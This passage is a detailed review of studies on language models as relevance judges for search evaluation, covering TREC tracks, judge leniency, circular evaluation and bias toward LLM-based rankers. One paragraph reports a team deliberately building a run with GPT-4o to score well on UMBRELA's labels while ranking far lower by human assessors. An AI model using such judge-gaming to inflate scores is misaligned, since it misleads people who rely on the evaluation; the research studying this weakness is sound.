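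| "do goldfish grow" | The query itself | 0 | Gemma gave most passages a 3; Mistral and Qwen resisted fairly well |

Gemma gave higher grades to an irrelevant passage that repeated the question than to one that answered it. This is the clearest evidence that words alone can produce a false positive. Repeating the question affected the other models' grades much less, so this is a weakness of particular models rather than model judges in general.

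Yu and colleagues also conclude from the first sentence that models fail to recognise meaning without shared words, because the models rarely gave a 3. But on the TREC scale, a 3 requires a passage to be about the query. A passage with one good sentence followed by unrelated text fits the definition of a 2, so only the labels of 0 and 1 are errors. Some of those may be due to vocabulary, since "cyprinids" is a much harder word than "goldfish" and a small model may not associate it with the carp family.

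### Passage length

A passage's length could also affect its label without changing the answer. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages to be shorter, longer, in the active voice or in the passive voice. Gemini then checked whether each version kept the original meaning, and the team discarded those that didn't.

The two grammatical rewrites had nearly identical effects. All four models consistently gave shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening passages raised grades that had started low, but sometimes lowered grades that had started high.

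The result for shorter passages is convincing because the grammatical rewrites serve as a control. If rewriting alone lowered grades, the grades of these rewrites should have fallen by as much. The result still depends on Gemini's judgement that the summaries had lost nothing important. The result for longer passages is weaker because the team chose them by the model's first grade. On a second reading, a passage graded 0 can only go up and one graded 3 can only go down, so some movement towards the middle would happen even if length had no effect. Length made no consistent difference in the nonsense passages of Alaofi and colleagues, except that GPT-4 made more errors on longer ones.

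All of these results come from one family of prompts and from collections with short queries and short passages. Yu and colleagues also warn that the models' training data may have included the TREC labels. That could inflate the models' agreement with the assessors, but it would not explain their responses to newly written sentences.

### Wrong subject, wrong details and partial answers

The inserted words and queries test whether a judge accepts text that shares the query's words but is about something else. Models also make this mistake with real passages. For the query "axon terminals" (the endings of nerve cells), Mohtadi and Demartini report that models sometimes accepted passages about terminals in finance.

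A passage can also be on the right topic but about the wrong entity, date or condition. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) prints an example in which a model gave a 2 to a passage about the growth of dolphin fish for the same query, "do goldfish grow", although according to one of the printed explanations the passage has no direct evidence about goldfish. The Salvation Army passage that Agichtein and colleagues print gives the date the organisation adopted its name, 1878, instead of the date it was founded, 1865. As an invented example of a wrong condition, a question about remote work for trainees might return a rule for permanent staff.

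Neither Alaofi and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues changed an entity or a date in an otherwise good answer, so their results provide little evidence about whether language models wrongly judge such passages relevant. This error is probably more important in practice than accepting random words, because real documents are much more likely to describe a related product, an earlier year or a different group of people than to consist of random words.

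Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested directly whether judges check the date, using answers instead of passages. Internet standards are published as numbered documents, and an official index records which document replaced which. From 48 replacements, they generated answers that cited an old document for a date after its replacement. They matched each one with similar-looking correct answers. One cited the same document for an earlier date, when it was still in force. Another cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that objected to every old document would wrongly reject both.

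The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence stating that the new document had replaced the old one. In some tests, they also received a line from a record of replacements. Half of the record's entries were missing, so it wrongly listed some replaced documents as in force. The table covers the 24 wrong answers whose entries were missing.

| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
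|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The strongest models can therefore detect a wrong date when given the evidence, but they often disregard that evidence when a record contradicts it. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude detected most of the wrong dates they had missed because of it, but they also raised some false alarms.

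The good results from the texts alone may partly reflect similar titles. The old and new titles were nearly identical in 33 of the 48 replacements and in every case where a judge mistook an update for a replacement. The judges did take dates into account, since they accepted nearly all answers that cited the same documents for an earlier date.

Partial answers are a third problem, because a judge may fill in what a passage leaves out. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes 15 questions, each with a checklist of ten elements that a full answer should contain. The generated answers include a random selection of these elements. Irrelevant or wrong statements on the same sub-topics replace some of the missing elements, so a judge cannot succeed by checking topics alone.

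In the paper's worked example, the answer contains five of the ten elements and one misleading substitute. The judge rejects the substitute and gets nine of its ten verdicts right. Its one mistake is to accept that the answer mentions an expansion valve, when it mentions expansion but no valve. One example cannot show how common this mistake is, but it does illustrate that a judge can reject a false statement and still accept something the text only suggests. A single label for the whole answer would hide this.

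### Where the errors cluster

Mohtadi and Demartini looked for patterns in ordinary passages instead of constructing new ones. They used labels from four models, including GPT-4o, for the 2019 and 2020 tracks. They converted each query-passage pair into a list of numbers, so that pairs with a similar relationship between query and passage lay close together, and grouped neighbouring pairs into clusters. One query's passages could fall into several clusters, so for each query they calculated the AC1 between model and assessors within each cluster and took the difference between the highest and lowest values. A large difference meant that the model agreed with the assessors much more on some kinds of passage for that query than on others.

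They then read through the ten queries with the most uneven agreement from each year. Many of these asked for a definition, concerned a policy, or had more than one possible meaning. The errors went in both directions:

| Query | What the models did |
|---|---|
| "axon terminals" | Accepted some passages about terminals in finance |
| "what is a alm" | Sometimes confused "alm" with "alms" |
| "nonconformity in earth science" | Treated a geological term as social opposition |
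| "Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation" | Rejected passages on Medicare's coverage of breathing devices that assessors had accepted |
| "wind turbine installation cost" and similar queries | Either accepted only passages with specific figures or let in unrelated financial material |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 tended to reject passages that the assessors had accepted. This fits the figures above, in which GPT-4o missed a third of the relevant passages. False negatives are therefore a concern as well as false positives.

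The list is more useful as a source of test cases than as a measure of which queries are hard. The gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of clusters and is unstable when clusters are small, so some queries will rank high by chance. Mohtadi and Demartini also do not count how many definition queries caused no trouble. Many queries in these tracks ask for definitions, so several would appear in any top ten.

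### Accepting a document for the right reason

A judge can label a passage correctly for a bad reason, such as matching a word from the question without recognising the answer elsewhere in the passage. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested this on a collection of Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted every part relevant to a query. They first had three models label whole articles as relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant articles came from different positions in a ranking that combined the results of many search systems. These are the results for the 2009 queries.

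| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected, ranks 1–100 | Irrelevant articles rejected, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% | 90% |

Every model rejected a smaller share of the irrelevant articles that ranked near the top. A judge's specificity therefore depends on how good the search system is. It also depends on the task. GPT-4o mini rejected 81 per cent of the top-ranked irrelevant Wikipedia articles but only 23 to 52 per cent of the irrelevant drilling reports, possibly because the Wikipedia prompt described in detail what the searcher wanted.

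The team then gave the models the relevant articles and asked them to copy out the relevant parts. With one set of examples in the prompt, Llama found 71 per cent of the text that people had highlighted, and about 52 per cent of what it selected was highlighted text. In four out of five articles, it selected more than half of the text. GPT-4.1 mini did better. With the examples that made it most precise, it found 72 per cent of the highlighted text, and 62 per cent of what it selected was highlighted. Both models were less precise when the relevant text was split into several parts, and Llama also did poorly when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

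A correct label from these models is therefore only moderate evidence that they found the answer. The test does not explain their false positives, because it covered only relevant articles. Little is known about how closely two people would agree on what to highlight, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary human disagreement.

Saha and colleagues also question whether shared words cause false positives. Among the irrelevant articles in the top 100, Llama's probability of relevance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with their BM25 scores, which measure shared words. Saha and colleagues present this as contrary to Alaofi and colleagues. But search systems had already selected these articles, so nearly all of them probably contained many of the query's words, and a correlation is usually weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies. The insertion tests are stronger evidence because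 they changed only the words. They show that shared words can cause false positives in some models. The Wikipedia result suggests that words are not the main cause among articles that a search has already returned.

### A judge that was stricter than people

Model judges are not always more generous than people. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) studies software agents that look up records of earlier tasks to help with new ones in a simulated household. A record of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet is useful for cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, although the objects differ. A record of heating the apple shares more words with the apple-cleaning task but follows a different procedure.

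GPT-5 scored each record from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as relevant. Human annotators labelled 200 of the retrieved records and marked 152 as irrelevant. GPT-5 rejected 89.5 per cent of those 152, but kappa was only 0.178. According to Krishnan, the annotators often accepted a record because part of its procedure was useful, while GPT-5 scored it below the cutoff. He therefore treats the model's labels as a conservative estimate of relevance.

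The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of GPT-5's judgements. It wrongly accepted 16 of the 152 irrelevant records, and a kappa of about 0.18 implies that it accepted only 12 or 13 of the 48 that people found relevant. GPT-5 was therefore clearly stricter than people, accepting about 28 records where they accepted 48. Even so, its precision was only about 0.44, meaning that people had rejected more than half of the records it accepted, much as with the lenient models in the drilling study.

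A stricter judge is therefore not necessarily more precise. GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators about which records were useful, not only about how useful a record had to be. The cutoff of 6 may also have contributed to its strictness. Krishnan chose it because higher values left some queries without any relevant records, and did not test lower values. Krishnan does not report how well the annotators agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much better a judge could have done.

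### Larger and newer models

Most of the controlled tests used models that are now old or very small. The evidence on newer models is mixed, partly because studies count over-rating differently.

Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Given only the query, the models together marked 71 per cent of the 2019 passages and 63 per cent of the 2020 passages as relevant, compared with 44 and 32 per cent for the assessors. The models appear far more lenient than the assessors, although the assessors' figures match the share of passages graded 1 or higher and so include related passages without an answer.

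The published grades for gpt-oss-120b differ less from the assessors' at the boundary that matters for question answering, between passages that are only related and those that answer the question (grades 2 and 3). The model gave a 2 or 3 to 29 per cent of the 2019 passages and 21 per cent of the 2020 passages, against 27 and 15 per cent for the assessors. Most of the extra passages it accepted were therefore ones it graded as only related. Similar totals do not mean that the model and the assessors chose the same passages, and its kappa on four grades was only about 0.4.

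Keller and colleagues also had language models expand each query into a description of what the searcher wanted and what would count as relevant. The descriptions reduced the share of passages marked 1 or higher to 60 and 51 per cent, but they could also make the judge too strict. When the description came from the query alone, gpt-oss-120b marked only about 11 per cent of passages 2 or 3 in both years, so in 2019 it must have missed more than half of the passages that contained an answer. The best descriptions also drew on one or more relevant and irrelevant passages for the query. With one of each, kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in 2019 and from 0.39 to 0.45 in 2020.

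Commercial models also differ in how strictly they grade. UMBRELA with GPT-4o was only somewhat more lenient than people on the 2019 to 2021 tracks. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that it gave 14,961 passages a grade of 0 and 3,063 a grade of 3, compared with 17,376 and 2,429 for people. GPT-5 was stricter than people on household procedures, while GPT-5 mini accepted about half of the Brazilian rules that were unanimously judged irrelevant in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. GPT-5.1 also rates passages higher than people do, especially when it reasons first, although some of those higher ratings may be right.

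None of these studies repeats the inserted-word tests on the strongest current models. GPT-4o resisted such insertions in 2024, so these models would probably ignore a query inserted into nonsense text. Their results on wrong dates are also encouraging, but those tests presented both documents side by side. A judge that labels one passage at a time usually has no evidence that a newer rule exists.

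## The TREC 2024 track: can model labels rank search systems as assessors do?

The controlled tests concern single passages, but many evaluators only want to know which search system is better, and a judge that mislabels many passages may still rank the systems correctly. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation tested this on a large scale. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that a model's labels could replace the assessors' for scoring whole systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

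### Two earlier studies

The disagreement goes back to 2023. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 relabel all 10,828 question-passage pairs that assessors had judged for the 2021 Deep Learning track, at a cost of about $112. The model's labels matched the assessors' poorly. With grades 0–1 counted as non-relevant and 2–3 as relevant, kappa was 0.26, and the published counts give a judge precision of 0.53 and a judge recall of 0.42. Of the 1,262 false positives, 805 were passages that the assessors had graded 1, meaning they were on topic but did not answer the question.

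The model's labels were much better at ranking the 63 submitted systems. Clarke and Dietz report a tau of 0.86 between this ranking and the official one for nDCG@10, and the best system kept first place. The model's labels distinguished fewer pairs of systems, with 69 per cent differing significantly on nDCG@10, compared with 74 per cent with the assessors' labels.

Faggioli and colleagues nevertheless warned against replacing human assessors. Search systems serve human readers, and nobody had shown that a model's errors were free of systematic bias. They also feared circular evaluation, in which the same model both ranks the passages and judges the ranking. This would inflate the system's score, perhaps to a perfect one, while systems that estimate relevance differently, such as BM25, might be at a disadvantage.

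Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They work at Microsoft and compared labels with feedback that Bing users gave on the results of their own searches. GPT-4 was 28 per cent more accurate than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost, and Microsoft's own employees were 24 per cent more accurate than the crowd workers. Bing had used model labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

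Bing still has trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent output every week, and a team investigates any change in how often their labels differ from the model's. Large changes are rare, and the team finds the model's labels correct as often as the assessors'.

Bing also used the searchers' feedback to choose a good prompt. When Thomas and colleagues reworded one prompt in 42 ways and tested the versions on the Robust04 news articles, kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and the wording gave no way to predict which versions would do well. A TREC track with new queries has no such feedback when judging starts, so a model judge there may not match Bing's accuracy.

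### What UMBRELA asks the model

Microsoft did not release its software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built an open version, *UMBRELA*, which prompts GPT-4o. The prompt contains the query, one passage and the four TREC grade definitions, but no labelled examples. The instructions are to consider what the searcher probably wanted, judge how well the passage matches that intention and how trustworthy it is, and then choose a final grade. The model returns only a number from 0 to 3, without reasons.

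One line in the prompt may encourage the model to accept passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. The prompt first defines the grades by whether the passage contains an answer, but an "important instruction" then describes them by topic. It assigns grade 1 to a passage "somewhat related to the topic" and grade 3 to one that "only and entirely refers to the topic". If the question is where an airport is, a guide that discusses only the airport's terminals should get a 1 under the definitions but arguably a 3 under this instruction. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test the prompt without that line.

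On the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023, UMBRELA's kappa with the assessors was 0.42 to 0.50 on merged grades and 0.31 to 0.37 on all four grades. Kendall's tau between the system rankings produced by UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels was 0.87 to 0.94. Some of the disagreements were the assessors' mistakes. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave a 3 to a passage about the stripes of the Thai flag, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

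*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 performs about as well as GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt, while smaller models do worse.

### Four ways to label one track

The 2024 track gave UMBRELA a harder test, because the queries were new and GPT-4o could not have seen their labels in training. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, a run being the full set of ranked results from one system. Each run listed 100 passages for each of 301 queries. The organisers compared four procedures:

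| Procedure | What UMBRELA does | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Label the passages |
| Filtered | Removes passages it considers irrelevant | Label the rest |
| Edited | Suggests a label for each passage | Correct the suggestions |
| Automatic | Labels the passages | Nothing |

Assessors labelled only 27 of the queries by the manual procedure. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the runs by nDCG@20, once with the manual labels and once with the automatic ones, and found a tau of 0.890 between the two rankings. The rankings therefore ordered roughly 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs differently. They were about as close as the rankings Voorhees obtained from different human assessors.

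For single queries, tau was only 0.553, so about 22 per cent of pairs came out in the opposite order. Errors that cancel out over 27 queries remain in the result for a single query. The labels will therefore often mislead a developer who uses them to find the questions on which a new version of a system does worse, even if they rank the two versions correctly overall.

The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, as in most earlier comparisons. Surprisingly, the filtered and edited procedures agreed no better with the manual ranking than the automatic one did. Upadhyay and colleagues infer that involving people in this way adds cost without an obvious benefit.

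That inference holds for ranking, where a lenient judge does little harm, but not necessarily for other uses of the labels. An assessor who sees only the passages UMBRELA kept can't recover the relevant ones it removed, but can reject its false positives. This helps when the goal is to know how many useful passages a system returns.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for measuring the effectiveness of whole runs, and that their results validate the use of language models in academic evaluations of this kind. Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of the co-authors, argues the opposite in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*.

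### Disagreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz object that a high tau over all runs is easy to achieve, because some systems are so weak that any judge will rank them near the bottom. Researchers who reuse a test collection usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the 60 best systems by the assessors' labels, tau was about 0.85. Among the 20 best it was 0.51, and the two sets of labels ranked 24 per cent of system pairs in opposite orders. The system that came first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth by the assessors', and the assessors' top system came sixth by UMBRELA's.

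Part of this drop would occur even if UMBRELA judged good systems as accurately as bad ones. The best systems have similar scores, so a small error is enough to swap two of them. If the scores of all 75 systems in Clarke and Dietz's analysis follow a bell curve, and UMBRELA's errors are equally large for every system, a tau of 0.89 over the full set should fall to roughly 0.85 among the best 60 and 0.75 among the best 20. The first prediction matches the observed value almost exactly, but the second is far above the observed 0.51. Under these assumptions, the narrower range of scores accounts for a little over a third of the drop from 0.89 to 0.51.

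The true share may well be larger. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, and a team's runs are often variants of one system, so the top scores may lie closer together than a bell curve implies. The tau of 0.51 is also uncertain because it is based on 20 systems and 27 queries. Among the best 15 systems, tau was slightly higher, at 0.56, although a narrower range of scores should have lowered it.

With fewer queries, each system's average contains more of the judge's random error. When Upadhyay and colleagues used only a third of the queries, tau fell to 0.768. More hand-labelled queries would probably have raised the figure for the top 20 too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences, but they reasonably add that uncertain evidence does not justify replacing people.

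Neither side reports how well a second set of human labels would have ranked the same 20 systems, so we can't tell how much worse UMBRELA is than another assessor at ranking the top systems. When Parry and colleagues had people relabel the 2019 track, the systems that used large language models changed places more than the rest, so two people might also disagree considerably about the best systems. Soboroff mentions a version of tau that counts only swaps between systems whose scores differ significantly. It would help here because many of the swaps in the top 20 may be between systems that the assessors' own labels cannot reliably separate.

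### Re-ranking every system with the judge's labels

Clarke and Dietz also simulated circular evaluation. They reordered the passages in every run by UMBRELA's grades, highest first, and kept the original order among passages with the same grade. They then scored the new runs twice, once with the assessors' labels and once with the same UMBRELA grades.

| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
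|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | Not given | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | Not given | −0.40 |

The negative tau for the best five systems is weak evidence because five systems form only ten pairs. Three pairs were in the same order in both rankings and seven were in the opposite order. A random order would produce a tau of −0.40 or lower 24 per cent of the time. Among the best 15 and 20, tau was already low before the re-ranking and fell by only 0.07.

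The drop in tau from 0.85 to 0.63 among the best 60 is more convincing, since the share of reversed pairs rose from about 8 to 18 per cent. Circularity could explain the drop, but so could giving every system the same final step, which makes the systems more alike and would lower tau with any judge. Re-ranking the runs with a different model's labels and then judging them with UMBRELA would have separated the two effects. Clarke and Dietz do not report such a test.

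The problem is clearest in the scores. After the re-ranking, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. A run sorted by UMBRELA's grades is in the best order UMBRELA's labels allow, so it can lose points only for passages it failed to retrieve. The model's score therefore no longer measures whether the ordering is good, and someone who saw only that score would think these systems had almost solved the task.

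The re-ranking also consistently improved the systems' scores under the assessors' labels. UMBRELA's grades therefore contain information about relevance, and a developer who wants a better search system has a good reason to use them, so circular evaluation can arise without any intention to cheat. One team submitted the track's baseline re-ranked with a similar prompt, which moved it from ninth to fourth place under the assessors' labels and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's.

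Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Clarke's team used GPT-4o, with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, to build a run designed to score well on UMBRELA's labels. It ranked 5th by those labels but 28th by the assessors'.

### Judging and retrieving as the same problem

Soboroff argues that circularity is unavoidable in principle, because a search system and a model judge both predict which passages are relevant. If the judge's predictions were the best available, developers would use the judge as the search system. Treating the judge's labels as the truth also means that no system can score higher than one that reproduces them. A system that is better than the judge must sometimes return a good passage that the judge rejects or leave out a bad one that it accepts, and the evaluation counts each of these improvements as an error.

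Soboroff accepts that human labels also set a ceiling, but he considers it appropriate because search systems are meant to understand documents as well as people do. With a model judge, the ceiling is that model's own performance, so a better model released the following year would appear worse.

The argument proves less than it may seem to. It shows that a system better than the judge cannot get a perfect score, but such a system can still beat weaker ones. Suppose a judge labels 80 per cent of passages correctly, and three invented systems label the same passages as relevant or not:

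| System | Labels that are correct | Labels that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| A, always right | 100% | 80% |
| B, with errors unrelated to the judge's | 70% | 62% |
| C, a copy of the judge | 80% | 100% |

The judge correctly places A above B, although A is better than the judge. It wrongly places C above A because C makes the same mistakes as the judge. A model judge can therefore rank systems that are better than itself, as long as none of them shares far more of the judge's errors than the others do. Human assessors make mistakes too, but a search system is less likely to reproduce a particular assessor's mistakes.

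The strongest answer to Soboroff is that the judge can be a large model that would be too slow and expensive to use in a search engine. Thomas and colleagues suggest that using its labels to train and evaluate smaller models may then be a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and that copying the large model's quirks may be less of a problem in that case. Faggioli and colleagues point out that this defence fails once somebody uses the large model to re-rank just a few passages per query, which is affordable. The two submissions from Clarke's team did this.

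Soboroff accepts an exception for judges that have information the search systems lack, such as a model trained on human labels for the queries in the evaluation. The topic classifiers of Gienapp and colleagues qualify, since each learns from the labels of the assessor who judged its topic. UMBRELA does not, because its prompt contains only the query, the passage and general instructions, all available to participants.

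Faggioli and colleagues reply that if a person supplies the extra information, people are still necessary, and if software collects it, a search system could collect it too. People therefore cannot be removed entirely, but they may not have to label every passage. A few human labels that the participants never see could be enough to give the judge an advantage.

### Do model judges favour rankers built on language models?

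If shared errors are the main danger, model judges should overrate search systems that use language models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report the first direct evidence that they do. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, used versions of its Gemini model as judges on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, with a prompt based on UMBRELA's.

Each ranker reordered the top 100 passages that BM25 had found for a query. Seven rankers used language models. Balog and colleagues compared them with artificial rankings, made by sorting the passages by the assessors' grades. They made some of these artificial rankings worse by swapping a few passages from the top with ones from the bottom. The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores for 2019.

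| Ranking | Assessors' labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5, a model trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted to compare pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Sorted by the assessors' grades | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
| The same, with the first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |

Both artificial rankings in the table score higher under the assessors' labels than every ranker that used a language model, but lower than all of them under Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues interpret this reversal as a clear and substantial bias towards rankers built on language models, and Clarke and Dietz cite it as such a bias.

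The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The artificial rankings are sorted by the assessors' labels, so scoring them with those labels is circular in the same way as scoring a re-ranked run with UMBRELA's labels. They necessarily score lower with labels from any judge, even a human, who disagrees with the assessors. The reversal shows that rankings do well when the labels used to score them resemble the labels used to sort them.

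BM25 provides a fairer comparison, because it uses neither a language model nor the assessors' labels. A judge biased towards language-model rankers should raise their scores more than BM25's. In 2019, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels raised BM25's score by 0.206 and the scores of the seven language-model rankers by 0.185 to 0.214. In 2020, the increases were 0.236 for BM25 and 0.199 to 0.239 for the language-model rankers. These numbers show no sign of a general bias, although the language-model rankers had less room to rise because their scores were already near the maximum of 1.

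The artificial rankings also explain why tau was so low in this study. Over all 14 rankings, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tau with the assessors was 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020, compared with 0.89 in the 2024 track. Without the six artificial rankings, tau calculated from the published scores is 0.86 in 2019 and 0.79 in 2020. As with the top 20 in 2024, the choice of systems can change tau more than the choice of judge does.

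There is better evidence that Gemini's labels are biased towards rankers that use Gemini. In 2020, the ranker that used Gemini 1.5 Flash came third of the seven under the assessors' labels but first under the labels of all three larger Gemini judges. The smallest Gemini judge agreed with the assessors no better than chance. In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels also put this ranker significantly ahead of a similar one built on another model, while the assessors' labels showed no significant difference.

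Balog and colleagues found no such preference for text written by a model. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade them higher.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that judging and ranking are the same problem and looked for the bias it predicts. They used eight re-rankers, models trained to reorder search results, as judges on the 2019 to 2023 Deep Learning tracks. Some re-rankers generate the word "true" or "false" for each passage, which can serve as a label. For the others, a passage counted as relevant if its score exceeded a threshold.

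According to the paper, the re-rankers outperform UMBRELA in about 40 to 50 per cent of cases, but this seems to count every case in which at least one of them does so. Individually, the six that generate labels directly equalled or beat UMBRELA's kappa in 3 of 30 comparisons and its tau in 11 of 60. The best family, Rank1, which reasons before it answers, came close, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.48 compared with UMBRELA's 0.42 to 0.50. Models built for ranking can therefore judge relevance almost as well as a prompted GPT-4o, which gives some support to Soboroff's claim that the two tasks are essentially the same.

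The bias was strong, with each re-ranker tending to give its highest scores to its own results and those of closely related models. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked its own results first and those of the 13-billion-parameter version second, while the larger version reversed that order. This bias is almost inevitable, because a re-ranker puts the passages it scores as most relevant at the top and then, as the judge, labels the same passages relevant.

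Two of the families also rated each other highly and Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to plain BM25. Rank1 also scored below them on the assessors' labels, but by less. Its score on those labels is probably too low, because in 2021 about a quarter of its top ten results had no human label and counted as irrelevant.

UMBRELA scored BM25 accurately in this test, which suggests that an evaluator can reduce the bias by choosing a judge unrelated to the systems under comparison. Some bias may remain. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Fröbe and colleagues in which judges modelled on UMBRELA favoured search systems that use language models.

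## The TREC 2025 track: weak agreement on labels, close agreement on rankings

In its second year, the TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation replaced short queries with requests of several sentences and added a task in which teams submitted relevance labels instead of search results. The gap between agreement on labels and agreement on rankings was wider than in 2024. Models matched only a minority of the assessors' labels, but using labels from a group of models produced almost the same ranking of search systems as using the assessors' labels.

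### Requests with several parts

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 of these requests. In one, a person wants to know how sport affects society, particularly through athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Hardly any passage could answer all of that, so the organisers split each request into sub-questions, nine for this one. A passage's grade depends on how many of them it covers.

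| Grade | Rule for the assessors |
|---|---|
| 4, perfectly relevant | Covers four or more sub-questions |
| 3, highly relevant | Covers two or three |
| 2, relevant | Covers one |
| 1, related | Gives general information but nothing specific |
| 0, irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the request |

A passage that is on topic but contains no answer still gets a 1, and one that contains an answer gets at least a 2. From grade 2 up, the grade now measures how many of the subjects a passage covers. A passage that thoroughly explains only athletes' pay gets a 2, while one that covers four of the subjects more briefly gets a 4.

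What counted as relevant depended heavily on software. It generated the requests from groups of related search queries, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 drafted the sub-questions, and people reviewed the lists and corrected any errors. Because no real person had made the requests, assessors had to use the sub-questions in place of an asker's intent.

### Agreement on labels

NIST's assessors judged passages for 22 requests, which they chose by preference. Five groups submitted labels, one of them the organisers. These are some of the results:

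| Source of the labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with the sub-questions, medium reasoning | 34% | 0.21 |
| Citation counts, run jcru-ablR | 32% | 0.01 |
| Citation counts, run jcru-ansR | 32% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 with the sub-questions | 29% | 0.10 |
| The organisers' ensemble | 27% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 with the sub-questions, better of two runs | 21% | 0.19 |

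The ensemble is a majority vote over labels from several variants of UMBRELA, according to NIST's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025). Its kappa was 0.18 and the best run's was 0.21, both well below the 0.31 to 0.37 that UMBRELA reached on the four grades of the Deep Learning tracks. The added fifth grade and the need to count sub-questions may explain part of the drop. The overview gives no kappas for merged grades, so we can't tell how many errors cross the boundary between grades 1 and 2. It also doesn't report how well two assessors agree on this scale.

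Giving a model the list of sub-questions did not reliably help. Judging by the run names, ten pairs of runs compare the same model with and without the list. The list raised kappa in five pairs and lowered it in the other five.

The two runs with 32 per cent agreement and a kappa near zero show why agreement alone is misleading. By agreement, they rank just behind the best run and ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini, but their kappas show that they did no better than chance. NIST's *jcru-ansR* (2025) and NIST's *jcru-ablR* (2025) explain that a system wrote a report on each request, and each document's label was the number of times the report cited it. A document cited three times need not cover three sub-questions, so these counts make poor grades, though they might still help to sort documents.

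The same problem affects other validations of model judges. Norman (2026) evaluated 21 judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers.

The agreement percentages in the table also seem inconsistent with the kappas. For GPT-4.1, 21 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.19 imply a chance agreement of only 2 or 3 per cent. Two labellers who use five grades in the same proportions agree by chance at least 20 per cent of the time. Chance agreement could be so low only if the model almost never used the grades the assessors used most, but then it could hardly have matched a fifth of their labels. The two columns therefore probably come from different counts. For example, passages that a run left unlabelled might lower its agreement but be excluded from its kappa. The overview does not define the agreement figure precisely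 enough to settle this.

### A rule that only the models received

The organisers' prompt for model judges uses the same five grades as the published scale for assessors but adds two rules. A passage must cover a sub-question in detail, not just mention it. The model must also lower the grade by 1 if the passage contains some material irrelevant to the request, and by 2 if it contains a lot.

One passage in the overview, printed for the sports request, shows how the second rule can change a label. The passage discusses sport as a mirror of society's values, and its label is 2 because it covers one sub-question, the societal impact of sport. It also contains an advertisement for an essay-writing service. A model that followed the prompt would deduct a grade for the advertisement and give the passage a 1, the grade for passages that contain no answer.

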